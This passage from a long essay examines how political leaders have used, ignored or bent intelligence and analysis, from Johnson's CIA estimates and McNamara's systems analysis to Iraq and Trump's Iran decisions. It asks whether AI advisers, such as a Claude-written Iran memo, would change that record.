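A leader who sincerely wants a check could try several independent models, preferably from different countries and with different sources of knowledge, as Bryson (2026) recommends in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, a set of answers to a journalist's questions about the Lee affair. The difference in sources is important. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes a study during Japan's February 2026 election in which researchers gave five models from three companies the profiles of imaginary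 voters and asked which party each voter should support. All five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions, which the researchers traced to the sources that the models could access. A leader who consulted those five would have heard the same opinion from each. Having staff hide the leader's view from the system, as suggested earlier, probably helps more.

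Bryson also thinks that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. By that standard, Lee behaved better than Trump, because Lee's post let the public test the answer and find its limits.

### Do officials follow only the advice they like?

Experiments on selective adherence give a more mixed picture than these stories. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran the best-known ones, three studies in the Netherlands reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The studies used the simpler predictive algorithms that governments had before chatbots. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 people, repeated that result and also found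 selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a machine or a person.

The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them careful. Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government had resigned over it. If so, officials can learn to resist advice that confirms their assumptions, though it may take a scandal like this one.

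Elected politicians may have trouble learning from AI analysis. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public services. They tended to misread evidence that conflicted with their existing attitudes, and giving them more evidence made the problem worse. The study did not involve AI, but a chatbot can produce a long answer with points on every side in seconds, and a politician who reads this way will find something in it to agree with, even if the answer is accurate.

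### Private use and crises

Everything known about these leaders' use of AI comes from their own disclosures or from leaks, and their experience gives other leaders little reason to be open. Kristersson described ordinary consultation and faced a backlash. Lee showed his evidence and was mocked nationwide. Trump refused to answer and faced no obvious consequences until an official talked to *Time*. Opponents' complaints are a poor guide to what voters mind, but a cautious leader would still conclude that silence is safer. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent the use of AI to support a public argument, compared with leaders privately asking it questions they wanted answered.

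In early 2025 *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which give a glimpse of how a minister uses AI out of public view. Min reports that Kyle had asked why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Kyle was criticized even though the questions were harmless. A minister who reads that story has a reason to use a private account next time, which would leave no official records to obtain.

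Staff use of AI is even harder to detect. None of the reports shows whether Lee's or Trump's briefings contained AI-written analysis, and a leader may not know either. An article in Lawfare argues that a president without a dedicated AI model would fall behind subordinates who had one, and treats adoption as inevitable.

No case shows a leader consulting AI during a crisis. The closest is a test that Alex de Waal, a conflict scholar at Tufts University, ran after the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2026. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, de Waal describes asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have sent the president before the attack, using only material published by 26 February. Claude took about four minutes. The memo put the chance of a rapid collapse of the Iranian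 government at 10–15%, a prolonged regional war at 40–50%, and a stalemate that strengthened hardliners at 35–45%. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting went, and it urged the administration to weigh the alternatives first.

De Waal checked the dates of the sources, but he wrote the prompt after the attack and asked for risks and ways Iran might retaliate. Asking about risks makes a cautious memo more likely, just as asking whether Venezuelans would welcome Maduro's capture makes an optimistic answer more likely. De Waal doesn't know what Trump's advisers told him about Iran or whether Trump listened.

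## How have leaders treated intelligence that contradicted them?

Raw Story's *Trump's ignored warnings, beaming applause and private fuming exposed* (2026) summarises accounts that Trump ignored explicit warnings about attacking Iran, enjoyed the applause when the attack first went well, and fumed in private as the gloomy projections came true. These accounts may make the warnings sound firmer than they were, because officials who warn against a war have good reason to tell reporters they did so once it goes badly. If the accounts are broadly right, though, Trump would have learned little from a cautious memo by Claude.

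A president might set such a warning aside because the analysts seem wrong, and a source with a better record could change the president's mind. But a president who suspects that the analysts are right may still refuse to be bound by them because of a public promise, an election or a wish to keep every option open. More accurate analysis does not remove those reasons, and it may make the president more eager to keep the analysis from people who could quote it.

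### Why leaders dislike doubt

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought that leaders and analysts clash because of their jobs, whoever holds them. In *The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence and Intelligence Reform* (2006), he argued that policymakers always say they want the best intelligence but don't actually want it, because it often raises doubts and challenges policy.

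The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises the reasons he gave in a later article. Presidents need the agencies' backing to sell a policy because the public trusts the agencies' judgment. They also need to feel at ease with their decisions, which is easier if one policy looks better than the alternatives in every respect. And a leader's doubts can spread to the people who have to carry out the policy and make it fail before it starts. Analysts, however, routinely find complications that make the choice less clear.

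Even reassuring intelligence can be unwelcome if it undermines a leader's case for a policy. The CIA told President Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, but he had justified his Vietnam policy by the domino theory, which held that they would.

James Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser, writes in *The Policymaker's Perspective* that policymakers often feel analysts list the obstacles to a policy and never the opportunities. Many analysts, he says, believe that pointing out opportunities would amount to supporting the policy and so break their neutrality. A president who asks an AI system for five ways to make the escorts succeed will get five. Leaders may therefore find AI more agreeable than human analysts for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

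The clash also affects what analysts write. Paul Pillar, who spent his career at the CIA, thinks leaders seldom need to pressure analysts directly. He explains in *The Perils of Politicization* that officers can tell what leaders want to hear from the leaders' speeches and reactions to earlier reports. Officers value compliments from senior policymakers, which go mostly to work that supports current policy, and an officer who has annoyed the White House once takes a bigger risk by doing it again. The officials who run an AI system also have careers to protect, even though the system does not.

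### Leaders who trust their own impressions

Disbelief often comes from a leader's confidence in their own reading of people. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s and how Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union's. It finds that intelligence agencies inferred an adversary's intentions mainly from its weapons, while leaders gave more weight to its actions and to vivid personal impressions, such as the other leader's tone and mood in a private meeting.

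Reagan held four summits with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and came to regard him almost as a friend. American agencies were reporting that Gorbachev's friendliness was a ploy to gain time while the Soviet Union grew stronger. Reagan "essentially ignored those assessments", Yarhi-Milo says in an interview with Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, similarly relied on Hitler's private assurances. Yarhi-Milo does not assess who read the adversary correctly, but trusting the adversary clearly worked out better for Reagan than for Chamberlain.

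A leader's disbelief is sometimes reasonable. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said that when he briefed Carter, he had to keep in mind that the president had just met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and he had not. The intelligence agencies also used circular reasoning. They assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those forces. An AI system that learned from their reports could easily repeat this reasoning.

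An AI system has not met the foreign leaders it assesses either, so a president could dismiss its view of them on the same grounds. But it may be more persuasive than a written estimate. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders neglect abstract, colourless evidence, and a chatbot can deliver the same evidence in conversation. A president who questions a chatbot for hours, as Trump reportedly did with Grok, may form something closer to a personal impression than he would from a table of weapons. Nobody seems to have tested this on leaders, and if it does happen, it would make weak analysis more persuasive as well as strong analysis.

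### Why bend an estimate instead of ignoring it?

Some leaders have risked a scandal by pressing intelligence agencies to change their conclusions, even though they were free to ignore them. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, explains that leaders want the agencies' support in public. Agencies control secret information, so their support suggests that the leader knows something the critics don't. An estimate full of caveats is useless for this purpose, and open disagreement from the agencies is worse.

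Rovner expects politicisation when a leader has made a public commitment and also faces a "critical constituency", a domestic group that could damage the policy or the leader's career. A leader who has made no commitment, or whose policy everyone supports, can ignore an unwelcome estimate. When the commitment is firm and the opposition strong, Rovner expects leaders to intervene directly to change specific conclusions. When either is weaker, they are more likely to hint at what they want to read.

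President Nixon despised the CIA and believed that he could do his own strategic analysis with the help of his national security adviser. Yet in 1969 his administration pressed the agency for a more ominous estimate of the Soviet SS-9 missile instead of ignoring its view. Nixon didn't need the CIA to tell him what to think, but its agreement would have helped him persuade other people.

Rovner tests the theory on six cases and finds that it explains them better than personal closeness or the way governments organise their agencies. In five of the six, however, leaders did politicise intelligence, so the cases help show how this happens but not how often committed and embattled leaders leave the analysts alone.

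A public commitment also changes how accurate a warning must be to stop a leader. Return to the president who is deciding whether to send escorts through the blockade, and who thinks the mission has a 70% chance of success. Count success as +1, failure as −1 and staying out as 0, so that the president sends the ships if the chance is above 50%. A source then warns that the mission will fail. If the president has promised in public to send the escorts, backing down costs *c*, and the ships sail whenever the chance of success is above

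(1 − *c*)/2.

With a cost of 0.7, that threshold falls to 15%.

| How often the source is right | Chance of success after its warning | Decision without a promise | Decision after a promise (*c* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | Send the escorts | Send the escorts |
| 90% | 21% | Stay out | Send the escorts |
| 95% | 11% | Stay out | Stay out |

The president who has promised nothing would go ahead despite a warning from a source that is right 60% of the time, but would call off the mission if the source were right 90% of the time. The president who has made the promise would go ahead in both cases, even while believing the better source and expecting to fail. An even more accurate source would stop that president too, but if backing down would hurt the president as much as a failed mission, the source would have to be right every time.

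### A forecast the president wanted

The best-known story of accurate analysis winning over a president comes from the Six-Day War of 1967. The CIA's chief historian recounts it in *Getting it Right* (Robarge, 2005). On 22 May Egypt closed Israel's route to the Red Sea, and Johnson was under pressure to arm Israel or support it openly. The next morning he asked Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, for an assessment. Helms had it ready in four hours because a task force had been tracking both sides since early that year. The assessment concluded that Israel could hold off Arab attacks on every front at once, or hold three fronts while mounting a major offensive on a fourth.

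Two days later Israel sent Washington a much gloomier estimate, in which Soviet-backed Arab armies badly outgunned its own. Within five hours, CIA analysts concluded that this was probably a ploy to get weapons and political support, and that the Soviet Union would stay out. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Helms, "if this is a mistake, it's a beaut", and Johnson ordered another check. The analysts stood by their view. Johnson refused an emergency airlift of arms and told Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, that his intelligence people were unanimous that Israel would "whip hell out of" its attackers. Israel struck on 5 June and won in six days.

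Robarge calls this a rare case of unpoliticised intelligence having a clear and immediate effect on policy. He adds that Johnson rewarded Helms by inviting him to every Tuesday lunch, where the president discussed foreign policy with a few close advisers. Helms had attended only occasionally before.

In *A seat at the president's table?*, Mainprize (2023) disputes both the effect and the reward. According to the president's daily diary, Helms attended two Tuesday lunches in the ten weeks before the war and two in the ten weeks after, and he remained a rare guest until Johnson left office. Much of the traditional account relies on Helms's own recollections, which are weaker evidence of who came to lunch than a diary that secretaries kept at the time.

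The forecast's effect on policy is harder to determine. Mainprize shows that Johnson had other reasons to stay out. He feared a clash with the Soviet Union, he was already fighting an unpopular war in Vietnam, senators had told his ministers that they opposed intervention, and more help for Israel would have alienated Arab governments. The forecast also wasn't new, since more than a year earlier a White House adviser had rated an Israeli defeat extremely unlikely, and Eban himself had admitted at the Pentagon that Israel expected to win. Mainprize concludes that Johnson probably asked for the CIA's paper so that he could rebuff Israel's requests.

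Johnson's order for a second check could support either historian. He might have wanted to be sure before deciding, or he might have wanted an answer he could defend to Eban. But Mainprize lists so many other motives that Johnson would probably have stayed out even if the CIA had been less optimistic. By the test set out at the start, he mostly agreed with the CIA rather than deferring to it.

An AI system with the same forecast would therefore not have changed Johnson's decision. The task would have suited AI, since Robarge attributes the analysts' success to a single clear question, hard data on the two armies and a crisis that lasted about three weeks. But an AI forecast might have been less useful to Johnson when he spoke to Eban. Eban might have blamed it on a technical fault, which was harder to do when Johnson could say that all his intelligence people agreed.

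### Ignored in 1964, bent in 1967

Johnson did not get the analysis he wanted on Vietnam. In 1964 the CIA's Office of National Estimates produced two papers that challenged the domino theory, the main argument for American intervention. They circulated widely in the White House but, by Rovner's account, drew little reaction. Nobody asked the analysts to defend or revise them. Johnson had avoided any firm commitment on Vietnam, and no strong opposition had yet formed to use the papers against him.

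By 1967 Johnson had committed himself to a strategy of attrition, which would work only if the enemy lost fighters faster than it could replace them. The CIA now argued that the enemy force was considerably larger than the American military's count. If so, attrition would take far longer than the government was telling the public, and might never work. By then Johnson had to worry about Congress, the public and the antiwar movement. This time the White House forced the CIA to accept the military's lower figure.

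Rovner notes that the evidence was ambiguous and that both sides had a plausible case, because they classified the enemy by different rules. Much of the dispute was about whether to count part-time village militia. The White House could have reported both counts, but it chose to suppress the disagreement.

Another explanation is how close each director was to Johnson. John McCone, the director in 1964, had a cold relationship with him, while Helms was on better terms with him in 1967 and so perhaps easier to pressure. Rovner accepts that this fits the general outcome but thinks domestic politics explains the timing better. Mainprize's diary evidence weakens the closeness explanation a little further, since Helms seems to have been less of an insider than historians had supposed.

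Other stories from these years suggest that Johnson had plenty of clear analysis. Robarge writes that R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis, rushed out a study that the White House had requested on escalating the war. It concluded that escalation would not be worthwhile, but Johnson announced the next day that he would go ahead. When Smith demanded to know how the president could do that, Helms replied that perhaps Johnson's daughter or an old friend had been in favour. On another occasion, Mainprize writes, Johnson asked Helms for a paper on Vietnam and added, "I'll tell you what I want included in it".

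Johnson could have ignored the 1964 papers just as easily if an AI system had written them. The same is true of Smith's study, which was fast, clear and exactly what the White House had ordered. The dispute over numbers might have gone differently, but probably not in the analysts' favour. An official could have told the system to leave out the militia, and it would have immediately produced the lower count, which would have been correct under that rule. In 1967 the White House had to overcome resistance from people, some of whom later wrote memoirs about it. If an AI system had simply followed instructions, there would have been no such memoirs, although there might have been a log.

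### Iraq and the estimate that few leaders read

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British leaders needed their intelligence agencies to be certain. The agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons programmes and was working on a nuclear one, but their evidence was thin and old. Rovner finds that their published assessments became more ominous in the second half of 2002 without new information to justify the change. By the middle of that year, President George W. Bush was committed to war and faced little opposition in the United States. In Britain, Tony Blair faced strong opposition but was not yet firmly committed. Rovner's theory predicts that pressure on the analysts would grow as each leader came to be both committed to war and facing strong opposition, and he finds that leaders in both countries did politicise the intelligence.

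The weapons estimate suited Bush, but other intelligence contradicted him. Analysts doubted that Saddam Hussein was collaborating with al-Qaida and that Iraq would become stable after an invasion. The administration went ahead anyway, and Pillar describes how it combined fragments of reporting to suggest an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaida. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case for war to the UN Security Council, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, sat directly behind him in view of the cameras.

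Jervis doubted that political pressure explains the mistaken weapons estimate. A critic disputes this in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Jervis argues that the agencies never endorsed the al-Qaida link, although the White House badly wanted them to. If they could resist on that question, he reasons, they could presumably have resisted on weapons too, so they must have believed what they wrote. Pillar's account suggests an answer. An agency can oppose the White House on only so many issues, and the dispute over al-Qaida exhausted any willingness officers might have had to question the existence of the weapons, which nearly everyone already believed in. Both explanations could be true of different people in the same agency. If Pillar is right, though, an agency's independence on one question is poor evidence of its independence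 on the next.

Probably no estimate could have stopped the Iraq war. The Duck of Minerva post cites an account that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, read the whole weapons estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had started before it was written. Members of Congress had asked for the estimate, and those who supported the war used it to justify their votes.

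If an AI system had raised the same doubts as the analysts about post-war Iraq, the administration would have treated them the same way, because Bush wasn't waiting for advice. A system working from the agencies' reports on weapons would probably have made the same mistake as the agencies. It might have stated its uncertainty more plainly, but that would have given the administration a reason not to mention its assessment.

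AI could also have lent authority to the government's case, as Tenet did. A government that cited a system with access to secret files could claim that the analysis was neutral because it came from a machine, and that it drew on inside knowledge. Critics could not question the system themselves, whereas President Lee's opponents were able to question Gemini.

### The 2007 Iran estimate

In December 2007 the American intelligence agencies published the main findings of a new estimate, judging with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Two years earlier they had said Iran was determined to build a weapon. In a footnote, they defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium. This excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors, although producing enough enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of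 making a bomb.

The findings hurt Bush's efforts to keep the threat of force credible and to hold together a coalition for sanctions. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), he recalled that he released them because he expected them to leak. He complained that they tied his hands on military action, because he could not see how to explain attacking the nuclear sites of a country that, according to his own agencies, had no active weapons programme. He also wondered whether the analysts were overcorrecting for their mistake on Iraq.

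Bush continued to doubt the estimate, but it still worked as a technocratic constraint on him because other people could cite it. We can't tell whether he would otherwise have attacked Iran. He had given few signs that he was about to, and a leader writing a memoir may prefer to say he had no choice. But the threat of an attack was useful to him even if he never meant to carry it out, and the estimate greatly weakened it.

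AI might have made the most difference in this case. If Bush had received the same judgment from a system that only he and a few aides used, he would have had no reason to fear a leak or to publish the judgment. He could have noted it, doubted it and gone on threatening Iran. If the output had also gone automatically to congressional committees, it would have constrained him about as much as the estimate did.

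The footnote also mattered because analysts could have described the same facts as a halt to weapon design or as steady progress in enrichment. Most newspaper readers would have drawn opposite conclusions from those two headlines.

### Iran and Venezuela since 2025

Trump has overridden his agencies more openly than his predecessors did. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. When a reporter reminded Trump of this in June, he answered that he didn't care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having one. Days later American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

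Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The administration pointed to later intelligence that the damage was severe. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, without giving a detailed reason. Many people linked the dismissal to the assessment because of the timing, but the timing alone doesn't prove a link.

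The motive is easier to see in the case of Venezuela. In March 2025 Trump invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged members of the gang Tren de Aragua, saying that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing it. In April the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint estimates, concluded that the government probably was not directing the gang. An aide to Gabbard had asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against her or the president, according to emails the *New York Times* reported in May. Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy that month. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

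If the emails are accurate, the aide worried about who would quote the memo, which closely fits Rovner's theory. Trump had committed himself in a public proclamation, and lawyers for the deported men were challenging it in court, where a contrary finding by his own agencies could seriously damage his case. The same conclusion from an AI system would have been just as unwelcome, and the more people trusted the system, the more it would have hurt his case.

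In 2026, Trump overrode pessimistic advice first to start a war and then to make a deal. Analysts' warnings before the February attack were reasons not to fight. Later, before Trump announced a deal with Tehran, the CIA director warned him and other officials that Iran was unwilling to make nuclear concessions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran unwilling to make nuclear concessions, CIA director warns, citing US intelligence*, which cites Axios. Deccan Chronicle's *Trump's Top Team Voices Doubts on Iran Deal* (2026) reported in June that Hegseth also raised questions in the internal discussions.

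Trump's confidence in his own judgment of what Iran's leaders would do could explain both decisions, and so could a dislike of having advisers narrow his choices. A fixed belief about Iran can't easily explain both. Confidence in his own judgment would be the kind of disbelief that Yarhi-Milo describes, and a better forecaster might in principle reduce it. Trump's reported admiration for Grok suggests that he doesn't distrust machines as such, but the only forecast that anyone has described him getting from it was encouraging.

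Leaders can also bypass their own intelligence agencies by listening to another country's. Arab News' *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (2026) describes several Israeli warnings over the previous year that Iran planned to assassinate Trump, with a sniper or a knife attacker at a public event. Israeli officials took some of them straight to senior White House officials, and American intelligence could not confirm them. Bodyguards are right to act on an unconfirmed threat, but such reports are riskier to use as evidence of Iran's intentions, because leaders remember vivid claims and can hear them before any analyst has compared them with other sources. When Johnson received an alarming Israeli estimate in 1967, by contrast, he had the CIA's opinion of it the same day.

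The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which is supposed to make such comparisons, has been shrinking. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed about 50 people in less than a week in June 2026, and that the deputy director was among those who left. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* counts six dismissals and 45 returns to other agencies. A source told CBS that these employees had no tasks or outdated ones, and neither report ties the removals to a disputed estimate. Even so, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that intelligence officers were terrified of showing Pulte information. Former officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump* warn that poorer sharing between agencies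 could leave policymakers with an incomplete picture. An AI system would have the same gaps if fear or poor sharing kept material out of it.

Dismissing an official attracts attention. Reporters asked why Collins had gone, and the memo he had overseen became far better known as a result. An administration that disliked an AI system's conclusions could instead change its instructions, restrict its sources or buy a different model, and describe any of these as routine maintenance. A president who feared being bound by the system would have much more reason to do this than one who simply doubted it. Others could find out only from a record held outside the president's control.

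## What happened when systems analysis began to bind decisions?

In 1961 the Pentagon adopted systems analysis, a method for comparing options and their costs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, used it for the next seven years to refuse requests from generals and admirals. An intelligence estimate describes a situation and leaves the choice to someone else, so systems analysis is a closer precedent than any CIA paper for an AI system that recommends a course of action.

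Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, developed systems analysis in the 1950s under Charles Hitch. McNamara made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller, and Hitch put a young RAND colleague, Alain Enthoven, in charge of the analysts. Enthoven (2019) recalls in *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* that McNamara wanted the analysts to report directly to him, so in 1965 President Johnson made Enthoven an assistant secretary.

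### How many warheads are enough?

Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, describes the steps of systems analysis. The analyst decides what the government is trying to achieve and how to measure it, lists the full range of ways to achieve it, and estimates what each would cost and accomplish. The best choice is the one that achieves the most for a given budget, or reaches a given goal at the lowest cost. The analyst compares options at the margin, asking what the next billion dollars would add rather than whether a weapon is useful.

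Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith showed how this worked for nuclear weapons in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The objective was to deter a Soviet attack, and officials measured it by "assured destruction", the ability to absorb such an attack and still destroy 20–25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. According to a passage quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, this yardstick was the secretary's judgment, which the president and Congress accepted.

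The alternatives included the B-70, a fast new bomber that the Air Force badly wanted, the Polaris missile submarine, and the Minuteman missile in its concrete silo. The analysts counted only weapons that would survive a Soviet attack and reach their targets. If a bomber cost twice as much per warhead as a missile and was half as likely to survive, each warhead it delivered would cost four times as much. The B-70 had roughly this problem, because a few missiles could destroy a whole force crowded onto a few airfields. Enthoven recalled the Air Force's reply in a 1980s American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*: a president could launch bombers on warning and call them back. The analysts answered that the bombers were so vulnerable that the president would *have* to launch them on warning.

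The last step was to ask how many warheads to buy. Enthoven and Smith's table gives the damage from one-megaton warheads that arrive after a Soviet first strike:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Industry destroyed | Industry added per extra 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% | 59 points |
| 200 | 21% | 72% | 13 points |
| 400 | 30% | 76% | 2 points |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 0.25 points |

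After 400 warheads, almost no industry worth targeting is left. Enthoven called this a "flat-of-the-curve" argument, and McNamara could use it to answer any general who wanted more.

But the curve flattens only for industry. Deaths keep rising, so someone who measured deterrence by deaths alone could have used the same table to ask for 800 megatons. The standard for deterrence also fell. McNamara first set it at destroying a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry, which fits the 400 megatons he calculated in 1964, according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*. By the lower standard of 1968, 200 megatons would have been enough, but nobody proposed halving the force.

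The number of missiles the United States built also did not depend on the table alone. According to the journalist David Halberstam, Kennedy's own staff thought a smaller force would be enough, and Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 Minutemen. McNamara replied that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

### What the secretary gained

Enthoven says that before 1961 the services were expected to bring the secretary one agreed proposal, which he could accept or reject. The Joint Chiefs recommended forces without giving their cost, and budget officials recommended spending without specifying which forces the money would buy. In 1961 the Navy gave McNamara a careful analysis of how many Polaris submarines the country needed, but the analysis left out the Air Force, which then controlled most of the strategic nuclear weapons.

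Enthoven's staff gave McNamara a range of possible military forces, with the cost of each and the arguments for and against it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this made the superior more likely to be informed. In the earlier example, the superior could master only one issue in five, and subordinates got their way on 72% of decisions. If analysts help the superior master three in five, the subordinates' share falls to 36%, although nobody's formal authority has changed.

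The services fought back through Congress. In March 1962 the House Armed Services Committee drafted a bill that would have ordered the Air Force to spend $491 million on the B-70, nearly three times what the administration had requested. Kennedy took the committee's chairman, Carl Vinson, for a walk in the White House garden, offered to have the programme studied again, and persuaded him to drop the order. The Air Force ended up with two prototypes.

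Kennedy wanted forces that could survive an attack, and the analysts told him which ones would. Johnson was more interested in domestic policy. Enthoven describes a 1966 meeting where Johnson told the assistant secretaries of defence that the money they saved could go to social programmes. Johnson gave the example of unemployed young men whom the government had trained as underwater welders. Both presidents had a secretary of defence who took most of the armed services' anger for decisions that suited the White House.

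McNamara embraced systems analysis because it strengthened him against his subordinates, but he didn't let it bind his own decisions. In 1962 military evaluators preferred Boeing's design for a fighter that the Air Force and Navy would share. McNamara chose General Dynamics, and when government auditors asked for the cost estimates behind his choice, they found almost no written record of them.

### Johnson and the missile defence

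Enthoven insisted that analysis should be the "servant of judgment", and his best example is the plan to defend American cities against Soviet missiles. McNamara told him and the secretary of the Army to go through their rival calculations together and either agree or write down exactly where they differed. Most of the disputes turned out not to matter. For example, the Army wanted the calculations to count "preferential defence", which meant abandoning some cities at the last minute to save others, but the results were much the same with or without it.

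The Army's key omission was the Soviet response to an American missile defence. Its analysts had taken their forecast of Soviet forces from the official intelligence estimates, which assumed that the United States would *not* build one. If it did, the Soviet Union could cheaply add decoys and extra warheads and make the defence useless. The final table therefore showed how well the defence would work if the Soviets ignored it and if they reacted in various ways. Enthoven thought it impossible to put a meaningful number on how likely each reaction was, so he left that judgment to McNamara.

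McNamara concluded that the full system would be a waste of money. But the Joint Chiefs and senior members of Congress wanted a missile defence, and Republicans were ready to campaign in 1968 on the lack of one. Johnson ordered a compromise. In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a thinner system meant to stop a small Chinese attack. In the same speech, he argued at length against building a large system.

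The analysis probably helped Johnson refuse the larger system, which Enthoven estimated would have cost many tens of billions of dollars, but it didn't stop him from building a smaller one for political reasons. The analysts never posed much threat to his discretion, because they worked for his defence secretary, who, as Malis describes, revised his own memoranda to match what the president decided. Enthoven had only two real conversations with Johnson in his years at the Pentagon, and neither was about a weapon.

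### Extending the method to the rest of government

In August 1965 President Johnson ordered the civilian departments to adopt the budgeting method that went with systems analysis, the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). PPBS groups all the costs of one purpose, such as nuclear retaliation or job training, instead of listing salaries, equipment and buildings as an ordinary budget does. It also projects those costs several years ahead. Officials can then compare what different ways of serving that purpose would cost. Departments had to send the Bureau of the Budget their multi-year plans, along with special studies and memoranda on their objectives and alternatives.

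Johnson could expect this to do for him what it had done for McNamara. Enthoven gives an example from a cabinet committee on oil. Coal producers and railways wanted the government to restrict oil imports further so that power stations would burn more coal, which would create jobs in Appalachia. The analysts found that each job would cost electricity users in the north-east at least $12,000 a year. They also expected nuclear power to make the question irrelevant soon. The government did not tighten the restrictions, and the analysts' estimate presumably made that decision easier to defend.

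Even Enthoven doubted that a president could spread systems analysis by decree, and he thought Johnson's order was more a hope than the start of a working system. The Pentagon had drawn on ten years of research at RAND, and its officers took the analysts seriously only because they knew McNamara did. Otherwise, Enthoven said, they would have bypassed the analysts and gone straight to McNamara.

In June 1971 the Nixon administration's budget office told departments that they no longer had to submit PPBS documents, but the Pentagon kept its version of the system.

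Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, had been sceptical from the beginning. In 1966 he argued that economists who measured efficiency left out political consequences that leaders can't ignore, such as the favours they have to repay, the enemies a decision makes, and the damage to their reputations. A president who rejects the "efficient" option may be rationally weighing those consequences. In 1969 Wildavsky added that nobody knew how to do what PPBS required. PPBS had worked better in Defence because a small group of talented people had spent years on the same problems. Elsewhere officials produced large amounts of paperwork that their superiors didn't use.

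Allen Schick, a budgeting specialist, put more weight on administration in his 1973 account of the system's demise. The government had introduced PPBS everywhere at once, with little preparation and too few analysts, and its promoters had offended the people who knew how budgets worked. Above all, the analysts never became part of departments' budgeting routines, which went on as before, and the analysis was extra paperwork. Harlow (1973), in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS*, sides more with Wildavsky, arguing that the system's supporters were naive about politics and that it failed for exactly the reasons early critics had given.

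If PPBS failed because good analysis was scarce, AI removes much of the problem, since a department no longer needs ten years of research and a large staff of economists to compare alternatives. AI also avoids much of the problem Schick identified. Officials already use it to draft papers they have to write anyway, so it has entered the routines that PPBS never reached. Wildavsky's point about political costs still applies, although a leader could at least use an AI system to estimate them.

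### How the services and Congress hit back

The military services also learned to use systems analysis. Rivalry began inside McNamara's own department, where the Pentagon's research office and Systems Analysis came to compete, according to *Thinking About America's Defense*, the memoir of the Air Force general Glenn Kent. Kent recalls that the head of research, Harold Brown, had him study every programme that might limit the damage from a nuclear attack. Kent later ran the Air Force's own analysis staff, and the other services built similar ones. Enthoven was pleased that everyone now argued from shared data. But the secretary lost part of his advantage, which had come from having analysts when his subordinates didn't.

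Members of Congress objected mainly because analysts kept finding facilities to close. Enthoven liked to tell the story of an old fort in South Dakota that had seen no action in a hundred years. The owners of the drugstore and petrol station across the street would threaten to finance their senator's next opponent if it closed. Senator Henry Jackson also held hearings on PPBS, where Enthoven testified that large mistakes in the cost of new weapons had become much less likely, but costs jumped the following year. James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst, warned the senators not to mistake analysis for science. Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019) credits the hearings with launching the career that made him defence secretary in 1973.

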